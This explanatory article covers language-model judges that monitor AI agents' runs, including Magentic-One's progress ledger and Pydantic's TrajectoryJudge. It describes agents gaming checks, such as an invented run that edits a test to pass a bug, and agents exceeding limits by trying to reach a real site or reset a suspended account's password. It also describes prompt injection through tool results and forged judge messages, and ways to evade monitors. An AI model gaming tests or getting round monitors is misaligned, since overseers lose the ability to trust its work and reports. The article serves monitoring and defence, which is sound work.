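# Using a second language model to judge an AI agent's run: reflection prompts, progress signals and their reliability

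## What a trajectory judge is and what its prompt contains

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It reads a request, chooses an action such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result, and chooses again until it finishes or reaches a set limit. Each action and its result form a step, and the ordered record of steps is a trajectory, whether or not the run has finished. A trajectory judge is a second language model that reads this record and returns a verdict, such as "on track" or "off track". Developers use these verdicts to compare agents and find their faults. They also use them during live runs to decide whether to intervene by sending the agent a message, undoing a step, changing the plan or stopping the run.

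People can also read trajectories, but slowly. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about two hours for one trajectory from SWE-bench, a standard set of software-repair tasks. A model is much faster, but its speed helps only if its verdict is right and acting on that verdict improves the run. Even a correct warning can come too late or interrupt an agent that was about to recover.

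*Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), a paper on small judges for coding agents, represents a trajectory after t steps as a list of pairs, (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ), where a is an action and o is what the agent observed afterwards. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents the judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing being judged, C is the context that comes with it (the request, the criteria, perhaps an example) and ŷ is the verdict. Such a judge has only the information in x and C, plus whatever it learned in training, so it cannot detect that the agent deleted a file if the log does not show it.

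The contents of the log affect what a judge can assess, and they vary in practice. The AI developer Anthropic counts the agent's reasoning and intermediate results as part of the record, which it calls a transcript. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, worked with a commercial data agent whose log left out its planning, so they had to drop the judges that assess plans.

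### Process or outcome, during or after, self or other

An outcome judgement assesses whether the finished task succeeded. A process judgement assesses, step by step, how the work is going or how it went. The two can disagree in either direction. Jia and colleagues describe an agent that reaches the user's goal by a roundabout path, and another that faithfully follows a plan that does not solve the problem. A program can often judge the outcome. For example, τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, compares the final state of a database with the correct one. Programs that can mark individual steps are much rarer, so language models are used to judge the process.

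Knowing the outcome can also bias a judgement of the process. In *When the Critic Falls Behind*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a system that analyses an agent's runs and then revises the agent's harness (the prompts, tools and memory around the model). They hide the final result from the judge and tell it not to guess, so that it scores only the agent's behaviour.

A judge used during a run can read only the steps so far, so it has to identify stalled progress without the final outcome. Pisupati and colleagues showed their judges nothing later than the step under review, although the human experts who checked the judges saw the whole trajectory. In one of their examples, a judge flagged a reasonable intermediate step in a coding task before the agent had had the chance to complete the work. A judge used after a run can also read the later steps and the outcome. Chen and colleagues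 have a separate prompt for analysing failed runs, which opens with the test results and instructs the model to find the step at which progress stopped. They say this step usually comes well before the end.

An agent can review its own work, or another model can review it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) showed models from 2024 and 2025 the same action either in a fresh conversation or as something the model had just done itself. Models rated the action as safer and more correct when it was presented as their own. In one setting, a model reviewing its own work was five times as likely to approve a code patch that had followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files. Naming the model as the author in the prompt had little effect. The bias came from the action's position in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually produced the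 action.

A judge needs a conversation separate from the agent's, but it can use the same model. Pisupati and colleagues tested whether judges score agents from their own model family more leniently and found no significant evidence that they do.

The idea began with self-review, and the early results are now dated. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, split the work between an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that writes a note for the next attempt. Their agent completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks over repeated trials. A crude rule triggered reflection when the agent repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or took more than 30 actions in all. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested self-review without outside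 help. GPT-4's score on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. It rose to 97.5% only when the researchers used the known answers to decide when to stop revising. They argued that earlier gains had depended on such answers. Their finding applies to the models of that time. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, later found that a range of open-weight models corrected errors the researchers had planted in their reasoning.

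### A reflection prompt and its parts

A reflection prompt is the text a developer sends to the judge. It contains the material to read and the rules for answering. The prompt below is for a coding agent whose user wants a failing test fixed. A program fills in the two fields in braces.

```
You are reviewing a coding agent's run.

REQUEST, in the user's exact words:
{request}

STEPS SO FAR, numbered, each with its action and result:
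{steps}

Is the run moving towards what the user asked for?
Judge the steps you can see. Do not guess how the run will end.

First write two to four sentences of reasoning that cite step numbers.
Then give one verdict:
  on_track     the steps serve the request, even if some attempts failed
  off_track    a step works against the request and still stands
  cannot_tell  the record lacks information you would need

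For off_track, give the number of the first such step and copy,
word for word, the part of it that shows the fault.
For cannot_tell, name the missing information.

Do not recommend a next action, a command or any code.
```

*PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) publishes a prompt with much the same structure. Its judge, called a reflector, reads the task, a summary of past actions, the available tools and the agent's current plan before the agent acts on that plan. The judge must answer PASS or FAIL. For each fault, it gives an error type from a fixed list, a description, "a direct quote" as evidence, and how the error would affect the task. The list has only three types: failing to check an answer against every condition in the request, persisting with a tool that does not work, and trusting search snippets without opening the page.

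On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require web browsing and other tools, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 46.1% to 58.2%, compared with 49.7% for a version of Reflexion. The gain comes from the whole system, because the reflector also rewrites faulty plans and the agent can request a new plan mid-run. But when Wang and colleagues removed only the list of error types, the score dropped to 50.3%, which is a good argument for telling a judge concretely what to look for.

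The user's exact words come first in the prompt because agents lose track of the task's conditions as they work. Nearly 65% of the errors that Wang and colleagues' reflector identified on GAIA were unchecked conditions. A judge that reads only the agent's paraphrase of the task can't check the work against conditions the paraphrase left out.

The steps in the history need to be numbered so that the verdict can cite specific ones. The history also needs to fit in the judge's context window. How often the judge reads the history, and how much of it, is a separate design choice. *Steer, Don't Solve* keeps the start of the trajectory and the most recent steps when the record is too long. Jia and colleagues remove duplicated messages. A summary saves more space, but the judge cannot quote anything the summary leaves out.

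How strict the judge is depends mostly on how the verdicts are worded. Pisupati and colleagues told their judge to report any error in a step, including needless or inefficient actions. Wang and colleagues told theirs to report only the two most critical errors and ignore anything easy to fix, but it still failed 74% of the plans it read. The example prompt includes the words "even if some attempts failed" so that the judge doesn't penalize ordinary trial and error.

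Chen and colleagues consider a criterion worth having only if good runs and bad runs would get different answers. They reject "the agent adapts its strategy when previous actions fail" because nearly every run fails it. They accept a rule that the next action should target a different mechanism after the same action has failed twice with the same error. They also require each criterion to describe something the agent does, since an agent that did nothing would satisfy a prohibition.

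Requiring the judge to quote the step lets a few lines of code check that the quoted words occur there and throw out a verdict that rests on invented evidence. Chen and colleagues likewise require a step number and a verbatim excerpt for every violation. The check does not show that the judge understood what it quoted. When experts reviewed 1,131 error flags from the judges in *Counsel*, they upheld 49% in full. In another 26%, the judge had found a real error but explained it badly, and in the remaining 25% there was no error.

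Pisupati and colleagues follow the common practice of asking the judge for its reasoning before its verdict. A language model writes its answer in order, so its reasoning can shape the verdict only if it comes first. The evidence for this practice is mixed, and most of it concerns judges of single answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that most judges became less consistent when they had to answer without explaining first, although a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly. In a fact-checking experiment in *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), reasoning first raised one small model's accuracy from 69.7% to 72.5% and lowered another's from 89.5% to 88.0%. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that giving the verdict before the critique was most accurate in five of eight settings.

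The amount of reasoning has a clearer effect on how well a judge assesses trajectories. In *Counsel*, experts rejected outright 41% of a judge model's flags at low reasoning effort and 16% of the same model's flags at high effort. A developer would do well to test the order and use high reasoning effort.

The "cannot tell" label lets the judge avoid guessing when the log has too little information, such as when a result is missing. Chen and colleagues also have a third label, "not applicable", for cases where the situation described in the criterion never arose. A prompt that checks several criteria may need both labels.

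The ban on recommending a next action restricts the judge to assessing the run. One reason for the ban is that the agent can see more of its workspace than the judge can. Designers set different limits on advice. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), the critic may advise on next steps but may not complete the task or supply a full sequence of actions.

### The prompt applied to six steps

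Suppose the user writes: "test_discount is failing. Find the bug in cart.py and fix it." The function should take 10% off a total of 200 and return 180. The trajectory below is invented.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `pytest -k discount` | `assert 190 == 180`, 1 failed |
| 2 | `cat cart.py` | `return total - percent` |
| 3 | `cat tests/test_cart.py` | `assert apply_discount(200, 10) == 180` |
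| 4 | Change the line in `cart.py` to `return total * (1 - percent)` and rerun the test | `assert -1800 == 180`, 1 failed |
| 5 | `git checkout cart.py && sed -i 's/== 180/== 190/' tests/test_cart.py` | Updated 1 path from the index |
| 6 | `pytest -k discount` | 1 passed |

At step 4 the agent had nearly solved the problem and only needed to divide the percentage by 100. At step 5 it put the bug back and changed the test to expect the wrong answer. A verdict that follows the prompt would look like this:

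```
reasoning: The user asked for a fix to the bug in cart.py. The attempt
  in step 4 failed, which is normal debugging. Step 5 restored the
  original bug and changed the expected value in the test, so the pass
  in step 6 shows only that the test now agrees with the bug.
verdict: off_track
step: 5
quote: sed -i 's/== 180/== 190/' tests/test_cart.py
```

An outcome check that looked only at the test result would have recorded a success. The verdict also depends on when the judge reads the run. After step 4 the right verdict is still "on track", because one failed attempt does not work against the goal. *Steer, Don't Solve* has its judge read every five or every ten steps. In this example, a judge reading every five steps would catch the edit as it happened, but one reading every ten would miss it because the agent stops before step 10.

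If the log had shown step 5 only as "edited 2 files", the pass would have looked suspicious, but the judge would have had no proof. The correct answer would then have been "cannot tell", with the contents of the edit listed as the missing information.

### Measuring a judge

To score a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with labels they trust, usually from human experts or tests. Recall is the share of real faults that the judge flags. A judge that flags 15 of 20 faulty runs has a recall of 75%. Jia and colleagues' group of specialised judges found 267 of the 281 errors that people had marked, a recall of 95%, while a single general-purpose judge found at best 154, or 55%.

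Recall alone is easy to inflate, because a judge that flags everything scores 100%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound runs or steps that the judge flags. If the same judge also flags 8 of the 80 sound runs, its false alarm rate is 10%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 15 out of 23, or 65%. Precision falls when faults are rarer. If the 20 faulty runs were among 1,000, a judge with the same recall and false alarm rate would raise 15 correct flags and 98 false alarms, and its precision would be 13%. The expert review in *Counsel* measures precision. It covers only trajectories in which a judge had flagged something, so it does not show what share of all errors the judges caught.

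Many judges return a score instead of a label, so someone must choose the cut-off above which a run is flagged. AUC, also written AUROC, evaluates the scores without a cut-off. It is the chance that the judge scores a randomly picked failing run as riskier than a randomly picked succeeding one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two failing runs get risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three succeeding runs get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The failing run has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. When Khullar and colleagues had models rate code patches in a fresh conversation, the ratings separated working patches from broken ones with an AUC of 0.99. When a model rated its own patch in the same reply, the AUC was 0.89, mainly because it rated broken patches higher.

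Macro-F1 penalizes a judge that ignores rare labels, even if its accuracy is high. For each label, F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 is the plain average over the labels. If nine of ten runs are on track and a judge always answers "on track", its accuracy is 90%. Its F1 is 0.95 for "on track" and 0 for "off track", so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers, human or machine, corrected for chance. The formula is (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Full agreement gives 1. Suppose two people label 100 steps, each calling 80 sound and 20 faulty, and they agree on 84. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, they would be expected to agree on 68% of steps (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Pisupati and colleagues use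 a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, which allows more than two labellers. Their three experts reached 0.78 on a shared batch of 15 trajectories. When experts disagree, no judge can agree with all of them, so part of any judge's measured error comes from the labels.

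## Microsoft's progress ledger: asking at every turn whether a team of agents is advancing

A judge can also direct the run it is judging. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a team of five AI agents from Microsoft Research, led by an orchestrator that plans the task and tells the other agents what to do. After each turn, which consists of one instruction and the response of the agent that carried it out, the orchestrator fills in a short form about whether the team is making progress. The four other agents are WebSurfer, which operates a web browser; FileSurfer, which reads documents; Coder, which writes programs; and ComputerTerminal, which runs them. ComputerTerminal is ordinary software, and the other three are language models with their own prompts and tools.

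Microsoft now ships the design as Magentic orchestration in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building multi-agent systems. The company announced stable versions for Python and .NET in *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026). Developers supply their own workers, but the standard orchestrator still uses the prompts from the 2024 paper, according to Microsoft's documentation.

### Two ledgers

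The orchestrator keeps two records. One, the task ledger, holds what the team knows and what it plans to do. Before any worker acts, the orchestrator lists the facts it has, the facts to look up, the facts to work out, and its educated guesses. The guesses let the model use information from its training while marking it as unconfirmed. The orchestrator then writes a plan in plain language that assigns each step to a worker. Neither the orchestrator nor the workers have to follow the plan exactly.

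The progress ledger is the form that the orchestrator fills in at every turn. Agent Framework gives its five fields these names:

| Field | Question | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `IsRequestSatisfied` | Is the task complete? | "Yes" ends the run |
| `IsInLoop` | Is the team repeating itself? | "Yes" counts as a stall |
| `IsProgressBeingMade` | Is the team moving forward? | "No" counts as a stall |
| `NextSpeaker` | Which worker acts next? | Selects the worker |
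| `InstructionOrQuestion` | What should that worker do? | Becomes its instruction |

The orchestrator answers from the task ledger and the team's conversation so far. It judges the outcome when it says whether the task is complete, and the process when it fills in the loop and progress fields. All three fields require a yes or no, so the orchestrator cannot answer "cannot tell" when it has too little information.

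The loop and progress fields overlap, but they can differ. A team that opens one irrelevant page after another makes no progress without repeating itself. A worker that scrolls down a long document repeats the same action but may be getting closer to the answer each time. If the orchestrator mistakes that scrolling for a loop, the turn counts as a stall even if the progress field is "yes".

### The stall counter

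Fourney and colleagues call the turn-by-turn cycle the inner loop and the planning cycle around it the outer loop. A counter of stalled turns connects them. In outline, the rule is:

```
after every turn:
    fill in the progress ledger
    if the request is satisfied:
        write the final answer and stop
    if the team is in a loop or not making progress:
        add 1 to the stall count
    otherwise:
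        lower the stall count
    if the stall count is above the limit:
        rewrite the facts and the plan, and start again
    otherwise:
        send the next instruction to the chosen worker
```

The stall limit was 2 in the 2024 experiments, so the third stall triggered a new plan. Microsoft's basic Agent Framework examples set it to 3, while its examples in which a person reviews the plan set it to 1. All these examples cap the run at ten rounds and two resets.

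Fourney and colleagues specify when the count rises but not how it falls. Microsoft's documentation refers to "consecutive" rounds without progress, which leaves open whether a round with progress resets the count to zero or only lowers it by one. If each such round resets the count, a team that alternates between small advances and dead ends can continue for a long time without a new plan.

When the count passes the limit, the orchestrator leaves the inner loop and reflects on what may have gone wrong, what it has learned and what it should do differently. It then updates the task ledger and revises the plan. All the workers clear their memory of the conversation, so they lose anything the orchestrator did not write down. After a false alarm, a team that was about to succeed therefore has to start again from the orchestrator's notes. A smaller drawback is the extra model calls. In a Magentic-One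 run that *AgentX* (2025) describes, recovery took two, one to update the facts and one to explain the failure and write a new plan.

Fourney and colleagues present the counter as a limited budget for recovering from small errors. It also gives some protection against the orchestrator's errors in judging progress. Suppose the orchestrator wrongly marks one sound turn in ten as a stall, and its errors are independent. With a limit of 2 and a count of zero, the next three sound turns have a 1 in 1,000 chance (0.1³) of triggering a new plan. But the counter also delays the response to real stalls. If the orchestrator recognises a stalled turn 70% of the time, it has only a 34% chance of recognising three in a row. The errors are unlikely to be independent, since the same model reads nearly the same conversation each time and can misread it the same way.

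### Eight turns through the counter

Suppose a user asks how many people visited a small maritime museum in 2022. The orchestrator plans to look up the number in the museum's annual report. In this example, the limit is 2, each good turn lowers the count by one, and a new plan resets it to zero.

| Turn | What happened | Loop? | Progress? | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WebSurfer finds the museum's list of annual reports | no | yes | 0 |
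| 2 | WebSurfer clicks on the 2022 report and gets an error | no | no | 1 |
| 3 | WebSurfer clicks on the same link and gets the same error | yes | no | 2 |
| 4 | WebSurfer downloads the 2023 report, which may include earlier figures | no | yes | 1 |
| 5 | FileSurfer searches it for "visitors" and finds only the title of a chart | no | no | 2 |
| 6 | FileSurfer searches it for "attendance" and finds nothing | no | no | 3: new plan |
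| 7 | WebSurfer finds a tourist board's page on museum attendance | no | yes | 0 |
| 8 | WebSurfer opens the table there and reads the 2022 figure | no | yes | 0: task complete |

Two fields have bad answers at turn 3, but the count rises by only one. After turn 6, the orchestrator records that the link to the 2022 report is dead and that the 2023 report shows attendance only in a chart. The real FileSurfer converts documents to text and cannot read charts, so more searching would not have helped. The new plan is to look for the number outside the museum's website. WebSurfer no longer has a record of the dead link, and only the note in the task ledger stops the team from trying it again.

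If a good turn reset the count to zero, the count would be 2 after turn 6, and the team would spend at least one more turn on the failing plan.

A single verdict can also change when the new plan comes. At turn 4, "yes" was reasonable because the 2023 report looked promising. The report turned out to be useless, and a "no" would have triggered the new plan two turns sooner. If the verdict at turn 5 had been a generous "yes" because FileSurfer had at least located the chart, the new plan would not have come until after turn 8.

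### What the 2024 experiments measured

Fourney and colleagues ran their experiments between August and October 2024, so the models are now old. In the basic version, OpenAI's GPT-4o filled every role that needed a language model. In a mixed version, o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, ran the outer loop and the Coder, while GPT-4o still handled the progress ledger. The basic version answered 32.3% of GAIA's test questions correctly and the mixed version 38.0%, compared with 92% for people.

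The researchers tested the orchestrator's contribution by replacing it with a simple one that only chose which agent acted next. Performance on GAIA's validation questions fell by 31%. This must be a relative drop, since a fall of 31 percentage points would have left the system with almost no correct answers. Removing a single worker lowered performance by 21% to 39%, so the full orchestrator mattered about as much as a worker did.

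However, the 31% drop doesn't isolate the effect of the progress verdicts. The simple orchestrator had no ledgers, plan, loop detection or way to give workers explicit instructions, and the loss of any of these could explain much of the drop. A more informative test would keep the plan and the instructions but replan on a fixed schedule, to see whether the verdicts work better than a timer.

The researchers also analysed the system's errors by having GPT-4o write a post-mortem for each run, label its faults, and then merge similar labels over several rounds. This produced ten labels, one of which covers tasks that went smoothly. The most common was "persistent-inefficient-actions", for agents that kept repeating a failed action, such as a web search with the same wording. The second most common was "insufficient-verification-steps", for results the team accepted without checking.

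These are the faults that the three verdict fields should catch. In one example from the analysis, the orchestrator repeatedly tells agents to follow a flawed approach. In another, it declares a task finished although nobody has checked that the necessary criteria were met. These faults are a reason to doubt the verdicts, though they do not show how often the verdicts were wrong. Some repetition would occur even with a perfect judge, because the counter waits for a third stall, and a correct verdict can still lead to a bad new plan. The labels also came from GPT-4o, the model that had done most of the work under review.

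Fourney and colleagues report that Magentic-One made dozens of model calls on most tasks, which could cost several dollars and take tens of minutes. They suspect that the system's overhead helps on long tasks but gets in the way on short ones. Their results on AssistantBench, a set of web research questions, fit this idea. The basic version scored lower than the best comparable system on easy questions (69.9% to 81%) but higher on hard ones (16.9% to 13.3%). Their results on GAIA do not fit, because the mixed version was slightly ahead of the best rival at the easiest level (54.8% to 53.8%) and behind it at the hardest (22.9% to 26.5%).

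### One model as judge and director

The main advantage of this arrangement is that a verdict leads directly to action. The orchestrator uses one form to record that the team is stuck and to write the next instruction. If the team stays stuck, the same model rewrites the plan using its own account of the failure. A judge that only warns the agent depends on the agent to understand the warning and act on it.

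The drawback is that the orchestrator assesses the results of its own plan. Khullar and colleagues found that models judge an action more favourably when it appears in the conversation as their own. Their experiments don't directly test Magentic-One, where the workers carry out the actions, though each action follows an instruction from the orchestrator. In the mixed version, o1-preview wrote the plans and GPT-4o assessed the progress. That version also gave the Coder a stronger model, so its higher score doesn't show whether separating the planner from the judge helped. Microsoft's code for the Magentic-One team in AutoGen, the library on which Fourney and colleagues built the system, accepts only one model for the whole orchestrator.

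Even an unbiased orchestrator that misunderstood the task while planning would judge progress by the same misunderstanding. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, includes a forum labeled Reddit that runs on different software. Some agents noticed the difference and tried to reach the real Reddit, until network restrictions stopped them. An orchestrator that thinks the task is on the real site would count going there as progress.

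The form also has no field for whether a step is acceptable. During development, a faulty configuration prevented agents from logging in to one test site. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, then tried to reset its password. A judge that checks only for loops and progress could easily approve the password reset because it is a new approach.

As a partial remedy, Agent Framework can have a person approve or revise each plan. After a stall, the reviewer sees the new plan and the latest progress ledger. The option is on by default in .NET and off in Python. But if the orchestrator never reports a stall, the reviewer sees only the first plan.

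Some tasks do not need a model to judge progress. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of agents that work on value-added tax cases, the orchestrator also has a task ledger and a progress ledger, but ordinary code maintains both. The code sends out subtasks in a fixed order, checks each output and retries failures up to a set number of times. This works because the researchers knew the order of the subtasks in advance and could check the outputs automatically. Microsoft recommends Magentic orchestration for tasks whose solution path is not known beforehand.

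Neither Fourney and colleagues nor Microsoft's documentation gives an accuracy figure for the progress field. The 2024 experiments scored only the final results, and Microsoft says the performance of its current version is untested outside the original design. OSWorld-Pro reports measurements for similar progress labels on computer tasks. Agent Framework emits the completed ledger once per round, so a developer could compare a sample of ledgers with human labels to measure the field's recall and false alarm rate for stalled turns.

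## Pydantic's trajectory judge: a second model that reviews a run at intervals

Microsoft's orchestrator judges every turn while the team waits. TrajectoryJudge, from the software company Pydantic, instead has a second model read the agent's recent work at intervals while the agent carries on. It is part of the Pydantic AI Harness, an open-source library of add-ons for AI agents. The judge can only send the agent a message, so it cannot choose the next action or replace the plan.

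Pydantic's documentation page *Trajectory Judge* places the judge between guardrails and evaluations. Guardrails enforce rules at fixed points, such as before a tool call. Evaluations score a run after it ends, when the only remedy is to run it again. Neither corrects an agent that drifts from its goal halfway through a long run. Pydantic says settings and defaults may change between minor releases because the library is still below version 1.0.

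### How a review works

A developer adds a judge to an agent with a few lines of Python:

```python
TrajectoryJudge(
    model='anthropic:claude-haiku-5-5',
    instructions='Flag any change to the figures in the report.',
    every=10,
    window=20_000,
)
```

The last two values are the defaults. `every` counts requests to the agent's model. One request usually corresponds to one step, although a model can ask for several tool calls at once. After every tenth response, the harness sends the judge a transcript of the recent user messages, agent messages, tool calls and tool results. Pydantic does not list the agent's standing instructions among the transcript's contents, so a developer who wants the judge to enforce them should repeat them in the judge's instructions.

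The judge must return one of two verdicts. If it returns `AllGood`, nothing happens. If it returns `Steer`, it includes a message that the agent's model receives with its next request. The judge can't answer "cannot tell", so when it has too little information, it has to either approve the run or interrupt it.

The judge reads a copy of the transcript in the background while the agent keeps working, so the review does not slow the run down. But the verdict applies to a slightly older state of the work. If a review takes as long as three requests, the agent takes three more steps before the message arrives, and by then it may have fixed the fault or built on it.

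The agent waits for each review only under durable execution, where a service such as Temporal records each operation so that a crashed run can resume. The service stores the verdict, so a resumed run gets the same message at the same point without a second review.

Each judge runs only one review at a time. If another review comes due before the current one finishes, the harness skips the new one so that a slow judge doesn't accumulate simultaneous calls. When the run ends, the harness cancels any unfinished review because no agent is left to receive the message.

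The transcript labels earlier corrections, so the judge can check whether the agent followed them. The harness recognises corrections by a type stored with each message, not by their wording. If an application sends the conversation to a web frontend and reads it back, it loses that type, and the judge then has no record of its earlier corrections.

### A run of 65 requests

By default, the judge reviews a run every 10 requests, so a run of 65 requests gets six reviews. Each covers at most 20,000 tokens of transcript (about 80,000 characters), so the judge reads at most 120,000 tokens. Without that limit, it would reread the whole run so far at each review, which would total 420,000 tokens if each request added 2,000. Several of Pydantic's examples review every 20 requests, which would reduce the same run to three reviews and at most 60,000 tokens.

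The interval also determines how long an error can go unseen. With a review every 10 requests, the first review starts before the agent has carried out the tool calls in the response to request 10, so their results are missing from the transcript. If one of those results reveals a fault, the agent takes ten more steps before the next review includes it, and a correction can arrive with request 21 at the earliest. With a review every 20 requests, the gap is 20 steps, and a skipped review doubles the gap at either interval.

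The judge doesn't review the last five steps, which include the final answer, so it never checks the agent's claim to have finished. It also doesn't review runs of fewer than ten requests.

False alarms accumulate over a run. Magentic-One changes the plan only after a third stall, but Pydantic's judge sends the agent a message after a single `Steer` verdict. If the judge wrongly flags a sound run in 10% of reviews, and its errors are independent, six reviews give a 47% chance of at least one needless correction. By default, that correction stays in the agent's conversation for the rest of the run. The agent may ignore it, so a false alarm is less disruptive than a forced new plan, but even a correct message can sometimes do harm.

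Each review also counts as at least one request towards any request limit the developer has set, so this run needs a limit of 71 or more to complete all its steps and reviews. A failed review can make a healthy run fail too. If the judge's provider is down, for example, the harness raises the error in the agent's run, either at the next scheduled review or at the end. Pydantic recommends a fallback model for developers who want to avoid this.

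### What the window can hide

When the transcript is longer than the window, the harness keeps the request that started the run and fills the remaining space with the most recent steps. Otherwise, a few large tool results could push out the request, and the judge would have to infer the user's goal. The harness cuts a very long request to half the window. In a continued conversation, only the current run's request is guaranteed to be kept, so a condition that the user set in an earlier run can be missing from the judge's input.

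The judge can also miss whole steps. Suppose the user asks for a faster monthly sales report with the same figures, the request takes 500 tokens, and each step adds 3,000. The window then has room for the last six and a half steps, but the agent takes ten between reviews. Over 65 steps, the judge reads the equivalent of 39.

Suppose the agent's new code produces wrong totals, and at step 12 the agent overwrites the file of expected figures with them. From step 14 on, every check passes because it compares the wrong totals with themselves. The review after request 20 covers the run only from partway through step 14, so the judge sees the user's request and a series of passing checks but not the overwrite, and it answers `AllGood`.

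A narrow window can also cause false alarms. In Pydantic's main example, the judge has to flag claims that lack evidence from files the agent read. If the agent reads a file at step 13 and cites it correctly at step 19, the window contains the claim but not the file, so the judge may flag a supported claim.

To cover every step, the window has to hold the request and everything since the last review, or 30,500 tokens in this example. Six reviews could then read up to 183,000 tokens in total. With the default window and a review every 20 requests, the judge misses part of the run once steps average more than about 975 tokens, and reading one long file can take far more than that. Even with full coverage, the judge could not compare step 45 with information from step 8, because the two would never appear in the same transcript.

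### One judge per concern

Pydantic advises adding a separate judge for each concern. In one of its examples, one judge looks for unsupported claims every 20 requests, and another, on a different company's model, looks for unrequested work every 10. In *When agents improve agents*, an article on Pydantic's website, Sanchez (2026) similarly recommends that model judges in general grade one quality at a time, preferably as pass or fail rather than on a five-point scale.

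Over 65 requests, these two judges would carry out nine reviews and read up to 180,000 tokens. They run independently, so the agent may receive two messages close together after requests 20, 40 and 60, and these may conflict. One judge could prompt the agent to gather more evidence while the other flags the extra reading as unrequested work. Each message carries its judge's name, so the source of a conflict is clear.

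### Labelling the judge's message

The agent must be able to tell that a correction comes from the judge. If it looked like a message from the user, the agent could treat the judge's suggestion as a new request. If it looked like an instruction from the application, it would have too much authority, because the judge has just read tool results that may contain text planted by an attacker. For example, if a web page contained an instruction to upload the project's passwords and the judge repeated it as advice, the attacker's words would reach the agent with the developer's authority.

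The harness therefore sends two pieces of text. One is a fixed note from the application, with the instruction to "follow it unless it conflicts with your instructions or the user's request". The other is the judge's message, inside a labelled element:

```
<judge_feedback judge="figures-check" ref="4be07a91c3d2568f">
Step 24 changed how the report rounds totals. Restore the old rounding.
</judge_feedback>
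```

The `ref` is a random code that also appears in the note, so the agent can tell a real correction from a forgery. A web page could contain its own `judge_feedback` element telling the agent to delete its backups, but the page's author could not have known the code, because it did not exist when the page was written. According to the note, the agent should treat any element without a matching code as ordinary text. An attacker who sees the code later in the run could copy it, so only the first element with that code counts.

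The judge's message might contain a fake closing tag or a fake system instruction. The harness sends the message unchanged but adds another note naming the judge as the author of that text.

These defences have gaps. The agent gets the note only with a genuine correction, so if the judge has answered only `AllGood` so far, the agent has no note to help it recognise a forgery. The judge has less protection than the agent. According to Pydantic's *Messages and chat history*, judges read a flattened transcript without the notes that mark imitation system text for the agent, so a malicious tool result could contain text meant to get the judge to approve the run.

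Labels also work only if the agent's model respects them. Pydantic's *Building Custom Capabilities* says that a tag shows a model where text came from but "doesn't prove it". Pydantic's published tests don't cover judge messages, but they cover a similar label on retry feedback, which asks a model to redo a faulty answer. When a tool result contained forged retry feedback, Claude Sonnet 5.5 resisted it in 23 of 24 runs with the current labels and warning notes, and in 16 of 24 with plainer labels and no notes. Two open-weight models, Qwen3 Next 80B and gpt-oss-120b, did not resist it in any of their 24 runs, even with the notes.

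Stronger labelling can also make a model reject real messages. GLM 5.3 followed real retry feedback in all 36 runs with the plainer labels but in only 39 of 48 with the current ones. When it refused, it said the feedback was fake.

### Simpler reminders and the missing accuracy figures

Pydantic recommends trying rule-based reminders before adding a judge, because a judge is worth using only when spotting the problem requires understanding the run. Pydantic's *System Reminders* describes the alternatives. The simplest is a fixed sentence that appears every few requests or when a condition holds, such as "Wrap up soon" after step 20. GoalReanchor points the agent back to the user's first request without calling another model. LLMReminder has a second model write a short reminder of the goal at each interval, whether or not the agent has drifted.

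Over 65 requests, with an interval of ten for the two that use a second model, they compare as follows:

| Component | Extra model calls | Messages to the agent | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoalReanchor | 0 | Up to 65, each visible for one request | No model call to wait for |
| LLMReminder | 6 | 6, which stay in the conversation | One model call per reminder |
| TrajectoryJudge | Up to 6 | 0 to 6, which stay in the conversation | None, except in durable execution |

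None of these can block an action. If the agent deletes a database at step 11, the judge can comment on it only after request 20, so Pydantic relies on guardrails to prevent forbidden actions.

Pydantic asks for the judge's messages to be "short, specific, and actionable", but doesn't say whether a message should name the next action or only the fault. Pydantic gives no accuracy figures for the judge, such as recall or false alarm rate, and doesn't compare runs with and without it. Sanchez calls models "unreliable graders" and advises developers to calibrate a judge against a person who knows the subject. Easton (2026), in *Score Freely with Pydantic Logfire*, gives the example of a customer-service agent that approves a refund for someone who does not qualify. An automated judge rates the run "helpful and polite", and only a person who knows the refund policy spots the error.

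A developer can record every verdict through the `on_verdict` setting and check a sample by hand, as with Magentic-One's ledgers. To test whether the verdicts improve the runs, the developer could run the same tasks with LLMReminder at the same interval, since it also uses a second model but sends its message without a verdict.

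## How much the judge should tell the agent: a verdict, a diagnosis or a next action

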